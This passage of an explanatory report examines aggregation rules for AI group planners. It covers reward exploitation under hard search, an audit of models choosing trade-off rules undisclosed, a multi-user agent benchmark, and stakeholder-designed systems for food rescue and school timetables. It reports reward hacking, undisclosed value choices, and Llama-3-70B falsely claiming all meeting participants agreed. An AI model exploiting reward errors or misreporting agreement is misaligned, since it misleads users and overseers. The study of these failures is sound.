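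where σ is the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the *N* plans. If the planner keeps the best half, the square root is 1, so the errors can cost at most σ. If it keeps only the best of 64 plans, they can cost up to 7.9σ, and with the best of 256, up to 16σ. This is the worst case, in which the reward overrates exactly the plans that the planner chooses. An error that affects every plan equally does no harm, as with a strict judge. Bakshi and Bose also prove that, if σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no way of favouring some plans over others can guarantee a gain.

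A reward needs to be accurate on the planner's own proposals, and its accuracy on other people's comparisons is a poor guide to that. In a version of the drawer task with 500 computer-generated labels, the reward was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. For a simulated hopping robot, the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data, measured step by step, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

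The human labels probably failed because the person couldn't decide some of the comparisons. The 97 per cent figure covers only pairs with a clear preference, and in 55 of the 300 pairs the person couldn't tell which clip was better. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in the correct order, but never when they used only the decided pairs, also in the correct order. The planner needed a reward that correctly ordered plans that looked almost equally good.

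This matters for group plans because the difficult comparisons are those like C against D, where one person gains and another loses. Annotators will often be unsure or disagree about them. If a developer discards those pairs to get cleaner labels, the reward may look more accurate without having been tested on the judgements that determine whose preferences prevail.

### Testing the reward on the planner's own plans

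Labelling the planner's behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from the planner's own attempts, hard search reached a true return of 834 instead of 504. Bakshi and Bose also used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how hard to search. This kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitated policy's return in the two tasks where hard search had done the most damage.

In that test the rankings came from the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for undecided pairs fixed the first result, but a person who shares the reward's mistakes still can't detect them. For the same reason, a developer who trains a planner with one judge model should not rely on that model to evaluate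 the finished plans.

The experiments are limited by their small reward models, two human labellers and mostly 10 runs per result. In one task, search also helped however many labels the reward had. Bakshi and Bose used an AI system for the derivations and code, though they say they checked all of it. More importantly, each robot task has a true reward, which a group plan doesn't have.

Hidden preference tables can fill part of that gap. A developer could save the planner at several points in training, have each version write new itineraries, and compare the reward's satisfaction scores with scores calculated from the tables. If the reward's scores keep rising while the table scores fall, the planner is exploiting the reward's mistakes about what people want. Zheng and colleagues compared the best version from the first 400 steps of each training run, so their comparison doesn't show whether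 longer training would have made the plans worse.

The tables can't do the same for the aggregation rule, because the rule's flaws may appear only late in training, even if the planner follows it perfectly. If the reward were the fairness ratio, for instance, a planner could learn to disappoint everyone, since the ratio of two negative scores can be higher than the ratio of two equal ones. A developer could look for such cases by showing people pairs of recent plans in which one traveller gains and another loses. People should be able to answer that they can't decide, and the developer should keep those answers.

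## Who may choose the aggregation rule

None of these tests can show whether C or D in Du's table is the right choice, so somebody has to choose between the rules that favour them. That person or group could be the developer who trains the planner, the operator who runs it (such as a travel agency or a school district), the model itself, or the stakeholders.

The developer has to pick a rule before the planner has any users, because GRPO needs a reward to train on. Developers are also best placed to discover how a rule behaves when a planner optimizes it, for example that the fairness ratio can rise when a plan disappoints everyone. But they never meet most of the groups they are choosing for. Forster and colleagues cite a warning that development teams often control a system's design even though their values may differ from those of other people it affects.

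An operator knows the setting and has to answer for the result. Parents who dislike a school timetable complain to the district, not to the company that wrote the software. But operators also have their own interests. A booking platform that earns commission, for example, would gain from a rule that favours whichever traveller likes expensive hotels.

The case for letting the model choose the rule is mostly practical. Like a judge model, it can adapt to each case, and it takes up nobody's time. But nobody can hold it responsible for the choice, and it may choose a different rule the next time.

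The stakeholders have the strongest claim to choose the rule, because they live with the plan. But You does better under max-min and Other does better under the sum, so once they have seen the ratings, arguing about the rule amounts to arguing about whether to choose C or D. They are more likely to agree beforehand, when neither knows which rule will help them. An operator can make agreement easier by setting a default rule and a few limits within which the group can choose another.

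### What models do when nobody has decided

Without such an arrangement, the model usually chooses the rule, and the choice often goes undisclosed. Du tested this with 2,000 pairs of users, each choosing one of five options. Half the pairs had random ratings from 0 to 10. The other half were people from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, who had rated the same five films. For 1,200 of the pairs, the highest total and the max-min rule favoured different options.

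Three models each received every case under three different instructions. The first asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third allowed the model to pick a reasonable approach and asked it to explain that approach briefly.

When the two rules disagreed and the prompt didn't mention who should decide, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the user kept the decision, the models nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a single option once in 1,200 of these cases, and the other two models never did. When the user delegated the decision, all three models recommended an option every time.

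The prompt had told the models to ask, which makes the near-zero figure less surprising. Their behaviour when both people had the same favourite is better evidence that they understood the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol then recommended an option in 100 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5 per cent and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8 per cent, although the user had still kept the decision. When the two people had different favourites but both rules picked the same option, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in 1.0 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 65.3 per cent and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 20.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's caution is defensible, because another rule, such as a Borda count, might have picked a different option.

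Delegating the decision to a model did not determine which option it would choose. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the highest total after the user had delegated the decision. Nearly all of each model's other choices matched the max-min rule. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models received the same prompt twice with no instruction about who should decide.

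| Model | Highest total, random ratings | Highest total, film ratings | Changed its choice on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 58.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8% | 40.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81.0% | 86.0% | 10.0% |

When Du told the models which of the two rules to apply, they all found the right option in all 1,500 trials, though larger groups make the task harder. So the differences between the models come from which option they pick when no rule is specified. An operator who switched from Qwen to Claude would roughly halve the share of film choices that went to the option with the highest total, without changing any stated policy. With Claude, about one pair in five would get a different recommendation if they asked again.

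Even giving a model permission to choose affected its recommendations. On the random ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5 per cent of its recommendations when the prompt didn't mention who should decide, and in 79.2 per cent when the prompt gave it permission to choose. Qwen's share rose from 59.2 to 81.0 per cent. Only the prompt that gave permission also asked for an explanation, which may have caused part of these changes.

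A developer can apparently get a model to ask which aggregation rule to use by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, which is useful. But the model asks "the user", who in the example with You and Other seems to be one of the two people with a stake in the outcome. If the photographer is typing, the photographer chooses the rule. A planner for groups would have to ask everyone.

The audit covers only pairs of users with explicit ratings, in a single exchange. The MovieLens users rated films separately and never had to agree on one. Du is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the developers of the three models may have changed them since the audit.

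### When the operator ranks the users

An operator can rank the users instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models follow such rankings. Its general formula is the usual weighted sum of users' satisfaction. Someone outside the model sets the weights, and hard limits restrict what the model may do and with whom it may share information.

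In the main test for conflicting requests, each simulated user has an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might ask the model to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The model must list the requests it accepts. It should respect the organisation's overall goals and follow the higher-ranked user where two requests conflict. This is much stricter than giving the chief executive a larger weight, because no benefit to the engineer can outweigh the higher rank.

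Yang and colleagues score the list with a measure called F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × 2 × number of requests correctly accepted ÷ (number accepted + number that should be accepted)

If a model should accept three of five requests and accepts all five, it scores 100 × 6 ÷ 8, or 75, so a model can score fairly high even if it ignores rank. Scores ranged from 14.8 for Llama-3-8B to 97.3 for Gemini-3-Pro. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. An operator whose ranks work with one version therefore needs to test them again with the next.

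Conflict also made the models worse at carrying out the requests they should follow. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent when users' requests were compatible to 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

A meeting-scheduling test is closer to planning a trip. Everyone counts equally, and the model has to find a time when all the required participants are free, asking for any availability it doesn't know. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases overall, with 85.2 per cent when participants disclosed everything and 75.0 per cent when they disclosed only part. Llama-3-70B sometimes reported that everyone had agreed even though one participant had said the time didn't suit them. A group can therefore choose a good aggregation rule and still get a bad plan if the model misreports who has agreed.

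These results measure obedience, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The test fixes the weights and ranks, so it can't show whether they are fair. Yang and colleagues call the hierarchy a feature of the benchmark, "not a recommendation", and warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on things like ownership and consent, and that users should be able to contest the model's decisions. On the Fuzhou trip, giving the highest rank to whoever pays would be easy to enforce, but the traveller who cannot hike would have good reason to object.

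### Food deliveries in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let stakeholders set the priorities of a real service. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery shops. A staff dispatcher chooses which organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, should receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often made the convenient choice, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted to lighten the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly, but sending food to those who need it most could mean longer drives for volunteers.

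Over a year, the researchers built 23 models of what individual stakeholders considered a good delivery: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed the process, ten said the model learned from their answers represented them better than the rule they had written.

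The answers depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she compared specific cases, she put more weight on travel time. She eventually chose the model based on the comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. So even a person's own weights may depend on who designs the questions.

For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants decided how many votes each group should have, and all but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Nearly all of them, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or tied for smallest. There were three staff models and eight for recipient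 organisations, so each staff member had about 15 per cent of the votes and each recipient organisation had 3 per cent.

The participants had less control than this suggests. The researchers chose the factors, based on earlier interviews, and they chose the Borda count. Participants generally approved of it, but three found it hard to think of an alternative. The researchers also averaged everyone's preferred vote shares, which was another aggregation rule. The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Lee and colleagues say they want to include these people in future.

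Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations from 2018. The table compares its choices with the dispatchers' actual decisions and with random choices among suitable recipients. Here, the Gini index of donations per organisation runs from 0 (all equal) to 100 (one organisation gets everything).

| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (random choice: 32) | 68 | 42 |
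| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The models did better on all three measures, so the dispatchers' habits had been wasting volunteers' time as well as leaving some organisations short. This doesn't show that voting was necessary, because the test didn't include a formula written by the staff alone, which might have achieved much the same by checking every recipient each time. The test was also a simulation in which recipients couldn't turn down deliveries and volunteers couldn't refuse to drive.

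The evidence about trust comes from interviews with a small number of participants. They said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, and eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her, though she still called the algorithm fair.

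Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use. Food Rescue Hero's later account, *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, describes a tool that the platform's developers created after working with Lee and another researcher. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. A dispatcher makes the final decision. The account doesn't mention stakeholders' models or votes. The two ranking factors are the ones staff had weighted most heavily in the original study. Data on food insecurity might have satisfied the volunteer, but the tool doesn't use them because they don't cover every area consistently. The dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue say the tool helps them reach underserved organisations, but the operator and the developers again set the priorities.

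### School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

In Boston, the operator kept control of the decision from the start. The main goal was to let teenagers sleep longer. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*, superintendent Tommy Chang hoped that up to 80 per cent of high schools could start after 8 a.m. Buses serve several schools each morning, so changing one school's start time affects others. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reported that officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs.

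Boston Public Schools reported survey responses from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) notes that surveyed parents in every school had opposing preferences. More responses therefore could not have settled whose start times should change.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated the timetable. Mathematics can't prove how to weigh teenagers' sleep against disrupted mornings for younger children, although Campus Safety Magazine described the team's task as finding the "mathematically proven best case scenario". The team's paper, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), describes a method with several objectives that lets school districts explore the trade-offs and choose. The district therefore appears to have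 set the priorities. Its governing board, the School Committee, unanimously approved the reform in December 2017.

The new timetable changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, as the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reported. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m., and opponents had collected more than 5,300 signatures by 11 December, according to adamg's *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017). Parents objected that they would have to pay for more after-school care if school finished earlier. The parents' group QUEST quotes one mother who told the School Committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", and a statement that the decision would harm families of colour. Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In his letter, which appears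 in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

The district kept the MIT team's bus routes, which Bertsimas and colleagues report saved $5 million a year and let it run 50 fewer buses without worsening service. Nearly everyone can accept cheaper routes to the same schools. But the timetable made some families worse off to benefit others, and the School Committee's formal authority wasn't enough to make the families who lost out accept it.

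Why it failed is less certain. Lee and colleagues blame officials and developers for overlooking values and constraints that mattered to families. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that stakeholders felt excluded, and Martin was one of the timetable's designers. Both explanations are plausible, but the plan also changed 84 per cent of the schools at once and might have provoked protests however the district had chosen it. We can't separate these causes from one case, but it does show that a survey of preferences isn't the same as consent to a trade-off, since thousands of people had answered questions before anyone saw what they would have to give up.

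Two of the same designers also worked on school hours in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* treats setting those hours as a policy problem as well as a mathematical one, because policymakers need time to weigh the consequences and reach a consensus. According to the Darden School of Business, the researchers generated thousands of reasonable timetables and built interactive tools for exploring them. The district chose new hours in the 2021–22 school year and saved more than $5 million in bus costs.

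This fits the view that people accept a trade-off more readily when they can examine the alternatives. But San Francisco also had to comply with a new state law on start times, which gave it a reason to change that Boston lacked. It is also unclear how much power parents had, because the Darden account describes tools for policymakers, while Drossman and colleagues say that principals, parents and others used the tools too.

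Choosing from a list still leaves power with whoever writes the list. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a related objection to another San Francisco system, which assigns children to schools using families' ranked lists. It argues that combining individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. A family can rank the available schools, for example, but can't use the ranking to demand a better one nearby.

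Language models could let far more people explore the alternatives. Drossman and colleagues simulated nearly 3,500 conversations about a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. One language model played a stakeholder, such as a principal or a parent, and another helped the stakeholder find a timetable. The pair found the stakeholder's best timetable in 65 per cent of conversations, compared with 17 per cent of single exchanges. But each conversation served only one stakeholder, so if ten principals each found a different ideal timetable for the whole district, the district would still have to choose one.
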